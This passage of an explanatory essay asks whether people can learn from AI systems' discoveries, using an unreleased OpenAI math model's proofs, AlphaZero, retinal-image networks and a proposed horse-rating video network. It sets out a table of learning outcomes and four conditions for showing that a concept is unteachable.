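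People also have a harder time learning from a model they cannot use. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and because the model is unreleased, mathematicians cannot ask it why it took a certain step or what would happen if they dropped an assumption. The company has released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results and says it will fund workshops on understanding the most important results.

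People will probably understand many of the proofs, since the theorems concern objects that mathematicians defined, the manuscripts are addressed to human readers, and a specialist could check every step of a correct proof. But someone can check every step and still not see why a theorem is true, as people found with the four-colour theorem. The number of results is another obstacle. If a specialist needed two months to understand each family of results, all 372 families would take one specialist 62 years. Many specialists could share the work, but models may produce new proofs faster than people can read the old ones. Most mathematics might then be true and useful but not understood by anyone, even if people could in principle have learned all of it.

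### What would count as unteachable

Attempts to learn from a machine can end in different ways.

| Outcome | What people can do | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Apply the concept to new cases and work out what would change it, without the machine | Some of AlphaZero's concepts, the differences in retinal blood vessels |
| Usable but not grasped | Rely on the machine's results without knowing why they hold | Whatever else the retina networks use, a computer-checked proof that nobody has followed |
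| Unteachable | Use the results at most, even after the best possible teaching | No established example |

The boundary between being taught and merely using a result is not sharp. Ophthalmologists who have learned to recognise a man's retina by its longer vessels have gained a new skill, but they may not know why the vessels differ. A concept can also move from one category to the other. In 2018 people could use the retinal cue without grasping any of it, but researchers have since taught part of it.

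To show that a concept was unteachable, researchers would have to rule out more ordinary explanations for people's failure to learn it.

1. The machine must have a real grasp of the subject. If its success depends on a shortcut, or if it cannot answer questions about new conditions, there may be nothing to teach.
2. The lessons must contain the concept. One way to check is to give the same examples to a new network and see whether it learns from them.
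3. The learners must have had a fair chance, including years of practice, various teaching methods, and any tools that help with speed and memory. They should also have learned other unfamiliar concepts from the same teachers.
4. Breaking the concept into parts must not help. People who could learn each part and then combine them would have learned the concept.

The chess study met the second condition, because networks had learned the concepts from examples. It fell far short of the third, since each grandmaster studied only a dozen or so puzzles. For most of the manuscripts, people have not yet tried to meet any of the conditions.

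Researchers could apply these conditions to an unnamed pattern in Colle's proposed video network. If the network's forecasts held up in new conditions, the researchers could show one group of trainers clips of horses with the network's ratings, and a second group the same clips with the ratings shuffled. If the first group became better at rating new horses without help, those trainers would have learned at least part of the pattern. If they did not improve even after years of practice with good tools, but a new network learned the pattern from the same clips, it would be a serious candidate for a concept that people cannot learn. Trainers could still use the ratings, much as mathematicians can use a theorem whose proof only a computer has checked.
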